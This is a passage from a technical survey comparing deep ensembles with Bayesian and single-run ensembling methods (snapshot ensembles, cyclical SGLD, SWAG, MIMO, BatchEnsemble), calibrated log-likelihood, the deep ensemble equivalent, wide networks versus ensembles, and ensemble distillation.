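Neither Ovadia and colleagues nor Fort and colleagues compared the methods at an equal number of forward passes. Someone who can run only ten passes per prediction needs such a comparison to choose which ten weight settings to use. In 2020, Ashukha and colleagues compared deep ensembles with seven other methods on the same architectures and datasets, at the same numbers of samples. They tested only on images from the same source as the training data, because Ovadia and colleagues had already covered corrupted images.

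### Scoring every method at its best temperature

A classifier can have a high negative log-likelihood (NLL) because it often confuses the classes or because it is overconfident. For example, in a two-class problem, network A always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.99 and is right on 90% of images, while network B always gives 0.85 and is right on 85%. A's NLL is −0.9 log 0.99 − 0.1 log 0.01 = 0.470 and B's is 0.423, so B scores better. Dividing A's logits by a temperature of 2.09 lowers its probability to 0.90 and its NLL to 0.325. B is already calibrated, so its NLL stays at 0.423. A now scores better, although both networks still predict the same class for every image as before.

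This matters for ensembles because averaging tends to soften probabilities. A method that averages fifty samples can beat a single overconfident network just by being less confident, which one tuned number could achieve with no extra passes. Ashukha and colleagues therefore score each method by its *calibrated log-likelihood*, the test log-likelihood at the best temperature:

CLL = max over T of (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; T)

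For an ensemble they first average the members' probabilities into p̄, and then apply the temperature to the result, as softmax(log p̄ / T).

Before the correction, variational inference, dropout and the Laplace approximation looked better than a plain single network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After it, the plain network matched them in most cases on three of the four architectures, and deep ensembles rose to first place on CIFAR-100 for two architectures.

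Tuning the temperature requires labelled images not used in training, but the CIFAR datasets come with only a training set and a test set. Holding back some of the training images would produce weaker networks than those in other papers, and tuning and scoring on the same test images would slightly inflate every method's score. Ashukha and colleagues therefore used what they call test-time cross-validation. They randomly split the test set in half, tuned the temperature on each half, and used it to score the other half. They averaged the scores over five such splits.

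They rejected two popular alternatives. The first measures how well a network's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Its scores are not comparable across networks, because each network makes different mistakes and the detection problem therefore differs between networks. The second is calibration error. Even an improved version of expected calibration error (ECE) ranked the methods differently depending on the number of bins and on a threshold for ignoring small probabilities.

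Later work gives the calibrated log-likelihood a firmer basis. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, split the loss of a classifier f into a calibration error and a *refinement error*, which is the lowest loss one could reach by remapping the classifier's output probabilities:

refinement error = min over g of Risk(g ∘ f)

In the example above, A's loss of 0.470 consists of 0.325 of refinement error and 0.145 of calibration error, while B's 0.423 is all refinement error. Berta and colleagues use the loss after temperature scaling to estimate the refinement error. Temperature scaling is only one kind of remapping, so the estimate can be too high, but the method has a single parameter and rarely overfits.

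Large ensembles also need temperature scaling. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, found that the best temperature for a very large ensemble can be above or below 1, depending on the dataset and the architecture. They got similar results whether they applied the temperature to each member before averaging or to the average, though the first was slightly better in most cases.

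Choosing ensemble members by how well each does alone can also mean stopping training too early. In *Post-Hoc Reversal*, Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which about 40% of the labels are wrong. A single network had its lowest test error at about epoch 5, but an ensemble of weight-averaged networks had its lowest at about epoch 60. The effect is strongest with noisy labels, so it probably matters less for the clean datasets that Ashukha and colleagues used.

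The calibrated log-likelihood adds little to a ranking by accuracy, because its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95. It also assumes that some labelled data from the same distribution as the test images is available. Temperature scaling did poorly under distribution shift in the experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, and a ranking of methods at their best temperatures may not hold under such shift.

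### The deep ensemble equivalent

A gain of 0.05 in log-likelihood may be large on one dataset and small on another. To put all results on one scale, Ashukha and colleagues convert each score into the number of independently trained networks that would match it. For a method m with k samples, the deep ensemble equivalent is

DEE(k) = min { l ≥ 1 : CLL_DE(l) ≥ CLL_m(k) }

where CLL_DE(l) is the mean calibrated log-likelihood of deep ensembles with l networks. They compute it for whole numbers and draw straight lines in between, so that l can be a fraction.

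Suppose that one network scores −0.80, an ensemble of two scores −0.72, and some method scores −0.74 with 50 samples. The method improves on one network by 0.06, while adding a second network improves the score by 0.08, so the method's DEE is 1 + 0.06/0.08 = 1.75. It uses 50 forward passes and scores slightly lower than the ensemble of two, which uses two.

The DEE scale starts at 1, so a method that does worse than a single network gets the same score as one that equals it. At the high end, small differences in NLL become large differences in DEE, because each network added to the ensemble improves its NLL by less. On ImageNet, the ensemble's calibrated NLL was 0.935 with one network, 0.823 with five, 0.805 with ten and 0.788 with fifty. Going from a DEE of 10 to 50 therefore lowers NLL by only 0.017, compared with 0.112 from 1 to 5.

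To draw the reference curve, Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks for each combination of four architectures and two CIFAR datasets, or 1,024 in total. The architectures were VGG16, ResNets with 110 and 164 layers, and WideResNet, which has fewer layers but many more filters in each. They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They used the same weight decay for every method on a given architecture, so that the methods shared the same prior, and mostly reused the settings from each method's original paper.

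### Collecting several networks from one run

Three of the competing methods raise and lower the learning rate in cycles during one long training run and save a series of networks from that run. A high rate produces large steps that can carry the weights out of a low-loss region, and a low rate lets the weights settle in one.

**Snapshot ensembles** come from Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*. They divide T training steps into M cycles. At step t the learning rate is

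α(t) = (α₀/2) · [cos(π · mod(t − 1, ⌈T/M⌉) / ⌈T/M⌉) + 1]

The learning rate starts each cycle at α₀, falls along a cosine curve almost to zero, and then jumps back to α₀. Snapshot ensembling saves the network's weights just before each jump. Huang and colleagues used cycles of 40 or 50 epochs on CIFAR, so five or six cycles fit into the usual training time for one network.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the saved networks were in different regions of weight space by measuring test error along straight lines between the last snapshot and each earlier one. Most lines crossed a region of higher error. They also tried two variations on CIFAR-100 with a 100-layer DenseNet, which had an error of 19.25% as a single network. Saving networks at intervals during an ordinary run, without cycles, gave an ensemble error of 19.30%. Starting every cycle from new random weights gave 18.38%, compared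 with 17.41% when each cycle continued from the previous one. The new starts presumably produced more varied networks, but 50 epochs were too few to train each one well.

**Cyclical SGLD** uses the same cosine schedule but adds noise near the end of each cycle. SGLD, short for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each step is a gradient step plus a random one:

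w ← w − α∇U(w) + √(2α) · ε

Here U is the negative log posterior, which the method estimates from a small batch of data, and ε is standard normal noise. With small steps, the noise keeps the weights moving around the basin instead of settling at its lowest point, so one cycle can supply several samples. *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) took three samples per cycle. On a toy mixture of 25 Gaussians, four cyclical chains found all 25 modes, while four ordinary SGLD chains found four between them. On CIFAR-100, twelve samples from four cycles formed four clusters in weight space.

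**Fast geometric ensembling** came out of work on low-loss paths between solutions. If networks different enough to be useful in an ensemble lie a short way along such a path, long learning-rate cycles are unnecessary. Garipov and colleagues trained a network for about 80% of the normal time, then ran cycles of only two to four epochs, saving the weights whenever the learning rate reached its minimum. For a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, successive saved networks were about 7 apart in weight space, compared with about 40 for snapshot ensembles. Two networks from one such run disagreed on 14.6% of test images, compared with 20.0% for two independent networks.

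### What each method was worth

The DEE values fell into three groups. The table gives them for a few passes and for many.

| Method | VGG16, CIFAR-10: 5 samples | 100 samples | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100: 5 samples | 100 samples | ResNet-50, ImageNet: 5 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensembles | 2.6 | 33.8 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 1.7 | 10.5 | 1.3 | 12.2 | – | – |
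| Fast geometric ensembling | 2.0 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| SWAG | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.6 | – | – |
| Variational inference | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Laplace approximation | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dropout | 1.0 | 1.1 | – | – | – | – |

Snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD, which can move between modes, did best after deep ensembles, and on CIFAR they kept improving as the number of samples grew. SWAG and fast geometric ensembling levelled off. With 100 samples on CIFAR, SWAG was equivalent to a deep ensemble of 2.0 to 6.0 networks, and fast geometric ensembling to one of 2.9 to 9.5. Variational inference, dropout and the Laplace approximation, which all build their distribution on one trained network, were equivalent to deep ensembles of one to three networks.

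Almost every method thus needed many more passes than a deep ensemble for the same score. The exception was WideResNet on CIFAR-10, where snapshot ensembles reached a DEE of 100 with about 70 samples. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the members of the deep ensemble had not trained for long enough or had an unsuitable learning-rate schedule. Either problem would inflate the DEE, because it is measured against that ensemble.

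The groups differ most clearly with many samples. With five passes, the methods that change mode had no general advantage over the local ones. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, five snapshots had a DEE of 1.0, below SWAG's 1.3 and fast geometric ensembling's 1.4. The snapshots were weak individually, and a single one had an error of 8.4%, against 4.7% for a normally trained network. On that task, two independent networks would do better than five samples from any of these methods.

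Ashukha and colleagues found that snapshot ensembles usually beat cyclical SGLD, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported the opposite. Zhang and colleagues ran both methods for the same number of cycles. On CIFAR-100, their cyclical SGLD averaged twelve networks and had an error of 20.55%, while their snapshot ensemble averaged four and had an error of 20.83%. Ashukha and colleagues gave both methods the same number of samples. Because snapshot ensembles save one network per cycle instead of three, they took about three times as long to train, and their samples were less alike.

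Even with an equal number of samples, the ranking was not consistent. Cyclical SGLD had the higher DEE at 100 samples for three of the four architectures on CIFAR-100, including ResNet-110 (12.2 versus 6.2). So although changing modes seems to help, it is not clear which way of doing it is better.

### Why more samples stop helping

Averaging can remove only the errors that samples do not share. Suppose that each of K samples makes an error with mean zero and variance s², and that every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the average is

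(1/K²) · [K s² + K(K − 1) r s²] = s² [r + (1 − r)/K]

As K grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving only the first. With r = 0.8, a hundred samples give a variance of 0.802s², and more samples cannot bring it below 0.8s². Two networks with r = 0.3 give a variance of 0.65s².

A rough equivalent of the DEE can be computed by setting 0.3 + 0.7/K equal to 0.8. This gives K = 1.4, so an unlimited number of the highly correlated samples gives the same squared error as 1.4 of the less correlated ones. The result is similar to the figures for dropout and the Laplace approximation, but the correlations were invented for the illustration. The model is also highly simplified, since it uses squared error instead of log-likelihood and assumes that all samples are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated. It does match the measurements of function-space diversity, in which predictions from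 samples around one solution were much more alike than those from independent runs.

The log loss behaves in a similar way. Suppose that the probability a random sample gives to the correct class of some image has mean μ and variance σ². Lobacheva and colleagues show that the expected loss of an average over n independent draws is

NLLₙ = −log μ + σ²/(2μ²n) + terms of order 1/n²

More draws shrink the second term but do not change −log μ. For a deep ensemble, μ is an average over training runs, while for a Gaussian around one solution it is an average over that Gaussian. If that solution and its neighbours are badly wrong about an image, more draws from the Gaussian will not correct the prediction. In experiments with VGG and WideResNet, the ensemble's loss followed a curve of this kind from the first network onwards, falling slightly more slowly than 1/n.

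Deep ensembles also level off, but at a lower loss. Methods that move between modes can keep improving for longer because new cycles may produce networks whose errors differ from those of earlier samples. Successive cycles are still related because each starts where the last one ended. This may be why 100 snapshots usually perform only as well as an ensemble of far fewer independently trained networks.

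### Spending the passes on altered images

The same forward passes can also be used for test-time augmentation, which needs no distribution over weights. This method averages the network's predictions over randomly cropped or mirrored versions of the image. Most image classifiers already train on such versions. Ashukha and colleagues gave each sample of each method its own random version, so the number of passes stayed the same.

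The table shows the calibrated NLL on ImageNet, where lower is better.

| | 5 passes | 10 passes | 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, augmented | 0.900 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| Variational inference, augmented | 0.905 | 0.851 | 0.805 |
| Laplace approximation, augmented | 0.906 | 0.855 | 0.809 |
| Deep ensemble, unaltered image | 0.823 | 0.805 | 0.788 |
| Deep ensemble, augmented | 0.855 | 0.793 | 0.739 |

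One network given 50 augmented copies of each image scored the same as ten independent networks given only the original. The single network needed five times as many forward passes but a tenth of the training and storage. Once all three methods used augmentation, sampling weights with variational inference or the Laplace approximation did no better than the single network on this task. A comparison without augmentation can therefore make a weak posterior approximation look more useful than it is.

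With only five passes, augmentation on one network performed far worse than five independent networks, and it made the five-member ensemble worse. The standard ImageNet crops can cut away much of an image, and five of them may be too few to average out the effect. With 50 passes, augmentation improved the ensemble more than increasing its size from ten members to fifty had, and it required no extra training.

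The temperature problem also occurs with augmentation. On ImageNet, augmentation raised the ensemble's accuracy but lowered its log-likelihood before temperature scaling; log-likelihood improved only at the best temperature. Milder crops did not harm calibration in this way, but harsher crops gave better final results after temperature tuning.

The gains were smaller on CIFAR. Altering the images reduced the calibrated NLL of a single ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 0.150 to 0.134 with ten passes, but a ten-member deep ensemble stayed at 0.112. The VGG16 and WideResNet ensembles became slightly worse. Ashukha and colleagues attribute this to the small size of CIFAR images, which leaves little room for different crops. The technique also requires knowing which changes to an input don't change the correct answer. Mirroring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its label, but there may be no equivalent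 for a row of medical measurements.

### When training is the scarce resource

Comparing methods at equal passes favours deep ensembles because it leaves out their long training time. Ashukha and colleagues also plotted DEE against training epochs, and the order reversed. On the CIFAR datasets, snapshot ensembles, cyclical SGLD and fast geometric ensembling on average matched deep ensembles with between a half and a fifth as many epochs. But they needed up to 25 times as much computation per prediction and had to store many more networks.

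For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, fifty samples from cyclical SGLD had a DEE of 7.4. Collecting them takes about 850 epochs, at three samples per 50-epoch cycle, while training the equivalent deep ensemble takes about 2,960, at 400 epochs per network. Cyclical SGLD therefore needs roughly 70% less training but about seven times as many forward passes per prediction. A research group that trains many models and tests each one briefly might accept that, but a company that serves millions of predictions a day from one model probably would not, unless it distilled the samples into a single network.

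Earlier experiments compared the methods mainly on training compute, so their results looked very favourable. Huang and colleagues found that a snapshot ensemble matched about two independent networks with the training compute of one. Garipov and colleagues reported the following error rates for ResNet-164, where one budget is the 150 epochs needed to train a single network.

| | CIFAR-100, one budget | CIFAR-100, three budgets | CIFAR-10, three budgets |
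|---|---|---|---|
| Independent networks | 21.5% | 18.59% | 3.77% |
| Snapshot ensembles | 20.9% | 18.91% | 4.30% |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 20.2% | 18.21% | 3.98% |

With only enough training time for one network, the independent "ensemble" is a single network, while fast geometric ensembling averages six, so its advantage there comes with six times as many forward passes. With enough training time for three networks, independent ensembles overtook snapshot ensembles on both datasets and fast geometric ensembling on CIFAR-10.

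The saving in training also depends on choosing the cycles well. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) notes that early snapshots are inaccurate, while late ones are accurate but less varied. Ashukha and colleagues warn that a poor choice of cycle length, maximum learning rate or snapshot schedule can eliminate the saving.

On ImageNet, snapshot ensembles had a DEE of 3.2 with ten samples, 4.0 with 25 and 4.2 with 50, levelling off much as the local methods had on CIFAR. Ashukha and colleagues blame the learning-rate schedule, which they took from the original paper. In earlier ImageNet experiments by Huang and colleagues, with 90 epochs in total, two cycles reduced the error from 24.01% to 23.33%, but three reduced it only to 23.96%. They guessed that cycles of fewer than 45 epochs were too short for the network to converge. Ashukha and colleagues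 used cycles of exactly 45 epochs. Longer cycles might restore the improvement, but they would save less training.

### Could a better approximation catch up?

Ashukha and colleagues concluded that methods confined to one mode could not compete with methods that explore several. They then asked whether more elaborate posterior approximations and better inference would narrow the gap. Their experiments do not rule this out, because the approximations they tested were crude.

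Variational inference trained only when it started from a finished network and most of the divergence term was multiplied by a factor between 0.001 and 0.00001. That term stops the Gaussian from shrinking towards a single point. With so little weight on it, the fitted distribution is probably much narrower than the posterior, even within one basin. Dropout in VGG16 affected only the fully connected layers. These results are therefore weak evidence about how well a good local posterior approximation could perform.

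SWAG and fast geometric ensembling performed as well as deep ensembles of several networks, while dropout matched barely more than one network, even though Ashukha and colleagues regard all three methods as covering a single mode. If they are right, a better-fitted distribution around one solution should be able to do at least as well as SWAG and fast geometric ensembling. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found whole low-loss volumes instead of single paths, and reported that ensembles drawn from these volumes beat deep ensembles after a few extra epochs of training. Their samples follow the shape of the low-loss region, which a simple Gaussian cannot do.

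Simple local sampling gave less encouraging results. Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, built ensembles of up to sixteen networks on CIFAR-10. Adding a mode always improved the Brier score. Saving ten networks from the last epochs of each run gave almost the same score as saving one, and sampling only the last layer's weights brought little or no improvement in most cases. Holodnak and Wollaber attribute this to their sampling techniques, which produced too little variety, and do not conclude that exploring a mode is useless.

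On small problems, better sampling can reverse the ranking. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), samples from a Markov chain started at one trained network beat an ensemble of 8,000 networks on a small table of radar measurements. For large models, where such chains usually require too much computation, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports that deep ensembles are still widely regarded as the best method available. An approximation that does worse than an ensemble on a large model may have missed most of the posterior, or it may have captured the posterior well, in which case the posterior itself predicts no better. Telling these cases apart requires samples close enough to the true posterior to rule out approximation error as the cause.

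## Spending the same computation on one larger network

A comparison at equal forward passes assumes that every pass runs a network of the same size, as does the deep ensemble equivalent, which counts copies of one architecture. But a system that can run four passes through a network can usually run one pass through a larger network instead. In a convolutional network, doubling the number of filters in every layer multiplies both the stored weights and the operations by about four, because each layer then connects twice as many inputs to twice as many outputs. The same budget therefore allows either four networks or one of twice the width. Ovadia and colleagues tried a double-width network, but their experiment doesn't show which option is better at equal computation, because their ensemble of ten used about two and a half times as much computation as the wider network.

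### Several narrow networks or one wide one

Practitioners have usually ensembled only the largest model they could train, believing that a bigger network reduces error more than several small ones. Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, tested this view by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs) per image. On CIFAR-10, eight copies of a narrow Wide ResNet reached 95% accuracy, the same as one network with four times as many filters per layer. The eight narrow networks used 80 million FLOPs in total, and the wide one used 150 million. This is close to the expected ratio of one half, since the wide network needs about sixteen times the operations of a narrow one.

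On ImageNet, Kondratyuk and colleagues used EfficientNets, a family of networks of increasing size, starting at b0. Two b3 networks beat one b4 with fewer operations, but no ensemble of b0 networks came close to b1 for the same amount of computation. They left out the strong image augmentation normally used with EfficientNets to see the effects of overfitting. This probably hurts large networks more, so the experiment may favour ensembles somewhat.

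*Wisdom of Committees* (2020) reports the same crossover on ImageNet. Ensembles gave more accuracy per operation than the largest EfficientNets and ResNets, while single networks were more accurate at small budgets. The suggested reason is that a large network's errors come mostly from variance, which differs between training runs and is reduced by averaging. Averaging helps small networks less because more of their error comes from bias, which all copies share.

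Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, held the number of stored weights fixed instead. Their standard WideResNet has 160 filters in its narrowest group of layers and 36.8 million weights. Dividing the width by four leaves 40 filters and 36.8/16 = 2.3 million weights, so sixteen of these thin networks fit in the memory of the original. On CIFAR-100, the single network classified 80.60% of test images correctly and the sixteen thin ones together classified 82.52% correctly, about a tenth fewer errors. Chirkova et al. tuned the learning rate and regularisation separately for each network size. Splitting the budget also improved the calibrated negative log-likelihood (NLL), and it helped a translation model as well as image classifiers. A single network was better only at the smallest budgets.

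The loss curve that Lobacheva and colleagues fitted to growing ensembles also helps explain the crossover, because its constants depend on the size of the networks. For n networks with s weights each, the calibrated NLL is roughly

L(n, s) ≈ c(s) + b(s)/n

where c(s) is the loss of an unlimited ensemble of networks of that size and b(s) is the most that averaging can remove. One network with the whole budget B scores c(B) + b(B), and a split into n networks scores c(B/n) + b(B/n)/n. The split wins if shrinking the networks raises c by less than averaging takes off.

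As a single network grows, its loss approaches a limit, and the gap to that limit shrinks roughly as 1/√s, where s is the number of weights. Quadrupling the weights therefore roughly halves the gap. An ensemble's loss also approaches a limit as networks are added, and quadrupling their number removes nearly three quarters of the remaining gap, but that limit is poor if the individual networks are too small.

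A single network and an ensemble that use the same memory can take different amounts of time to run. Lobacheva and colleagues timed VGG networks on a graphics processor, running the ensemble members one after another. A network four times the standard size took 111 seconds to make its test predictions, while four standard networks took 132 seconds. Splitting one standard network into eight increased the time by a larger proportion, from 33 seconds to 54, or 6.8 seconds per small network. Very small networks leave much of the processor idle, although several could run on it at once.

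### Whether a larger network with the same score is as reliable

These experiments mostly measured performance on ordinary test images, but people often choose ensembles for their behaviour on shifted data. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether a single network that scores as well as an ensemble on ordinary images is also as reliable on shifted ones. They trained five copies of each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and compared the resulting ensembles with more than 200 single networks from earlier studies. Their shifted test sets contained corrupted images, newly collected images, and CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet.

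They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as U = 1 − Σ p(c)², summed over the classes c. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. For an ensemble it splits exactly into two parts:

U(average prediction) = average U of the members + variance of the members

Suppose two networks give two classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The mean prediction, (0.7, 0.3), has an uncertainty of 0.42. The difference between 0.42 and 0.34 is the variance, 0.08, which measures how much the networks disagree.

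Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, as Fort and colleagues had reported. They traced the increase to each network being less certain on shifted images. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, the variance among members' predictions differed between shifted and ordinary data by at most a few percentage points, and often not significantly. Disagreement therefore added almost nothing to the members' individual uncertainty as a warning of shift.

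They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet of the same depth. Both had a Brier score (summed over classes, not averaged) of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one. Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured against the same baseline. But the correlation was about as high as that between two ensembles with equal scores, so averaging seems to help on much the same images as extra width.

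Their broadest test plotted each model's performance on ordinary images against its performance on shifted ones. Single networks fell close to a line, so accuracy on the original test set largely predicted accuracy on the shifted one. Ensembles followed nearly the same line, with fitted coefficients within 1% of those for single networks. Ensembles showed no separate advantage in NLL or Brier score either. On this evidence, an ensemble does better on shifted data because it is a better classifier in general, and a single network that matches it on ordinary images should also match it on shifted ones.

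None of the shifted sets in these tests contained unfamiliar classes, such as the house numbers that Fort and colleagues showed to networks trained on CIFAR-10. The results are therefore less informative about inputs that belong to none of the classes a network has learned. Abe and colleagues matched models by score rather than by computation, and they acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

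Abe and colleagues advise against treating the members of a deep ensemble as true posterior samples. In an example where they could do exact Bayesian inference, the posterior variance was higher on shifted inputs even after they controlled for observation noise, but deep ensembles did not show this pattern.

### Several members from one set of weights

Two methods try to avoid the choice by fitting several members into nearly the memory or computation of one network. **BatchEnsemble**, which Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, introduced, gives all members one shared weight matrix W in each layer. Member i uses

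Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and rᵢ and sᵢ are two vectors that belong to that member. In practice the member multiplies the layer's inputs by rᵢ, applies W, and multiplies the outputs by sᵢ. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 shared weights, and each member adds only 1,024 numbers. Four members of a ResNet-32 needed 10% more weights than one network, while a full ensemble of four needs 300% more. On CIFAR-100 the accuracy was 78.3% for one network, 80.3% for BatchEnsemble and 81.0% for the full ensemble.

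The saving is mainly in memory. Each member still has to process the image separately, although a processor with spare capacity can run the members in parallel. Wen and colleagues report a threefold speed-up from doing this.

**MIMO** (multi-input multi-output) also saves computation. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) widened the first layer of a network to take, say, three images at once and gave the network three output layers. During training the three images are unrelated, and each output has to classify its own image. Features of the other two images don't help with this, so the network splits into three nearly separate subnetworks. At test time all three inputs receive the same image, and the prediction is the average of the three outputs. One pass gives predictions from three ensemble members, with only 0.03% more weights.

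Havasi and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-100 using a 28-layer wide ResNet. The thin networks in the table have half the usual number of filters, so four of them together have about as many weights as one standard network.

| | Accuracy | NLL | NLL, corrupted images | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 79.8% | 0.875 | 2.70 | 0.63 |
| MIMO, 3 members | 82.0% | 0.690 | 2.28 | 0.64 |
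| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 81.5% | 0.740 | 2.49 | 2.55 |
| Four thin networks | 81.5% | 0.694 | 2.19 | 0.82 |
| Four standard networks | 82.7% | 0.666 | 2.27 | 2.54 |

The four thin networks beat the single network with the same amount of memory, and they had the lowest NLL of any method on corrupted images. BatchEnsemble was as slow as four full networks in this test and scored worse than the thin networks, so it makes sense mainly when there isn't enough memory for separate networks of the desired width. These scores do not include temperature scaling, which would probably help the single network most.

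BatchEnsemble's weakness is that its members resemble one another. Havasi and colleagues found that the members disagreed less than independent networks did. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* reports almost no disagreement among members on handwritten digits and a cosine similarity of about 1 between their weights. Wen and colleagues had found diversity close to that of a full ensemble, but only when training data were limited. They suggest that with less data the weights stay closer to their starting values, so the members' different random vectors have more effect.

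On CIFAR-10, MIMO's subnetworks disagreed with one another as much as independently trained networks did. Almost every internal unit responded to only one of the inputs, and the subnetworks lay in separate basins of the loss. A network with three output layers but a single shared input produced nearly identical members, so the subnetworks need separate inputs to differ.

The independent subnetworks split one network's capacity, so each is somewhat weaker than a full network, and the benefit peaked at two to four members. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 could not hold even two independent subnetworks, so Havasi and colleagues gave both inputs the same image 60% of the time during training. This let the subnetworks share features but made their predictions more alike. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.5%, the same as for four separate networks. Training MIMO took about as much computation as training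 an ensemble.

The same benchmark includes a ResNet-50 with twice as many filters, which took 1.67 milliseconds per image on ImageNet, compared with 2.62 for an ensemble of four ordinary ResNet-50s. The wide network was more accurate on both clean images (77.9% against 77.5%) and corrupted ones (45.0% against 42.1%). The ensemble had lower NLL on clean images (0.877 against 0.938) and much better calibration. On this task, the larger network looks like the better choice for accuracy, and perhaps for probabilities too, since temperature scaling might remove some of the ensemble's advantage there.

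### Language models when data are scarce

Kim and colleagues studied the same choice for language models that have only 200 million tokens of text but unlimited computation. Training a larger model on so little text, or repeating the text too often, eventually made the loss worse. Weight decay up to thirty times stronger than usual fixed this. The loss on new text then fell steadily with the number of parameters N, in billions:

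L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

No single model, however large, should therefore get below 3.43 with this recipe. The ensembles average their members' logits rather than their probabilities, but as with probability averaging, an ensemble's loss can't exceed the average loss of its members.

| What grows without limit | Estimated limiting loss |
|---|---|
| Size of one model | 3.43 |
| Number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
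| The same, with training settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 |
| Both the number of models and their size | 3.17 |

An ensemble of four models already has an advantage. With 300 million parameters per model, its loss was 3.37, while the fitted curve gives about 3.47 for one model of 1.2 billion. Large ensembles did best when each member trained for more epochs with less weight decay, which makes the individual models overfit more. Members can be too small for ensembling to help, since even an unlimited number of 150-million-parameter models would do worse than the limit for a single model.

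The limits are extrapolated from four model sizes, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and from ensembles of at most five in the tuning experiments. Repeating the single-model fit with three random seeds changed its limit by at most 0.02, much less than the gap between one model and an ensemble.

Larger models do better in more ordinary conditions. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares S models, each with N parameters and D training tokens, with one larger model in two ways. The larger model has either SN parameters and the same D tokens, which matches the ensemble's computation for both training and prediction, or √S·N parameters and √S·D tokens, which matches the training computation alone. When S is 4, the larger model in the second comparison has twice as many parameters as each ensemble member, trains on twice as much text, and needs half as many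 operations per prediction as the ensemble. Most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model in both comparisons. The gap generally narrowed with scale, and a theoretical argument in the paper implies that ensembles have the lower loss beyond some scale.

The image and text results are consistent if the best choice depends on whether one network can still make good use of more capacity. A small EfficientNet on ImageNet can, and so can a language model with plenty of fresh text, so a larger network is better in those cases. A standard WideResNet on CIFAR-100 gains little from extra width, and a 300-million-parameter model with 200 million tokens is already large for its data, so several networks work better there. Lobacheva and colleagues could usually predict the best split between network size and number of networks, or one next to it, after training six networks of each size.

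An ensemble's members can also train in parallel. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) recommends independent runs for this reason when pretraining models for tabular data. In that setting, the ensemble beat its best member.

### Distilling the ensemble into one network

Ensemble distillation dates back at least to 2006, when Bucila and colleagues compressed large ensembles into smaller models. Hinton and colleagues developed it for neural networks in 2015. In a version for text, Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the real and generated text.

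A single model of that size had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had a loss of 3.32. The distilled model reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the improvement with an eighth of the ensemble's computation per prediction. It matched an ensemble of four, and its loss was below the estimated limit for a single model trained in the ordinary way, however large.

Much of this gain may not require an ensemble. Kim and colleagues used one 300-million-parameter model to teach a new model of the same size. The student outperformed its teacher, reaching a loss of about 3.43. Its improvement over the best ordinary model was roughly two thirds of the distilled ensemble's. They cite a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li that such self-distillation implicitly combines the teacher with the freshly initialised student. If the theory is right, the student gets some of the benefit of a two-model ensemble.

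The distillation experiments measured loss on similar text and accuracy on standard benchmarks, so they don't show whether the student's probabilities are as reliable as the ensemble's on shifted data. A distilled network also returns only one set of probabilities. An application that uses disagreement between members, for instance to choose which examples a person should label next, would still need the ensemble or a student trained to reproduce each member's predictions.

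## A near-exact posterior sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

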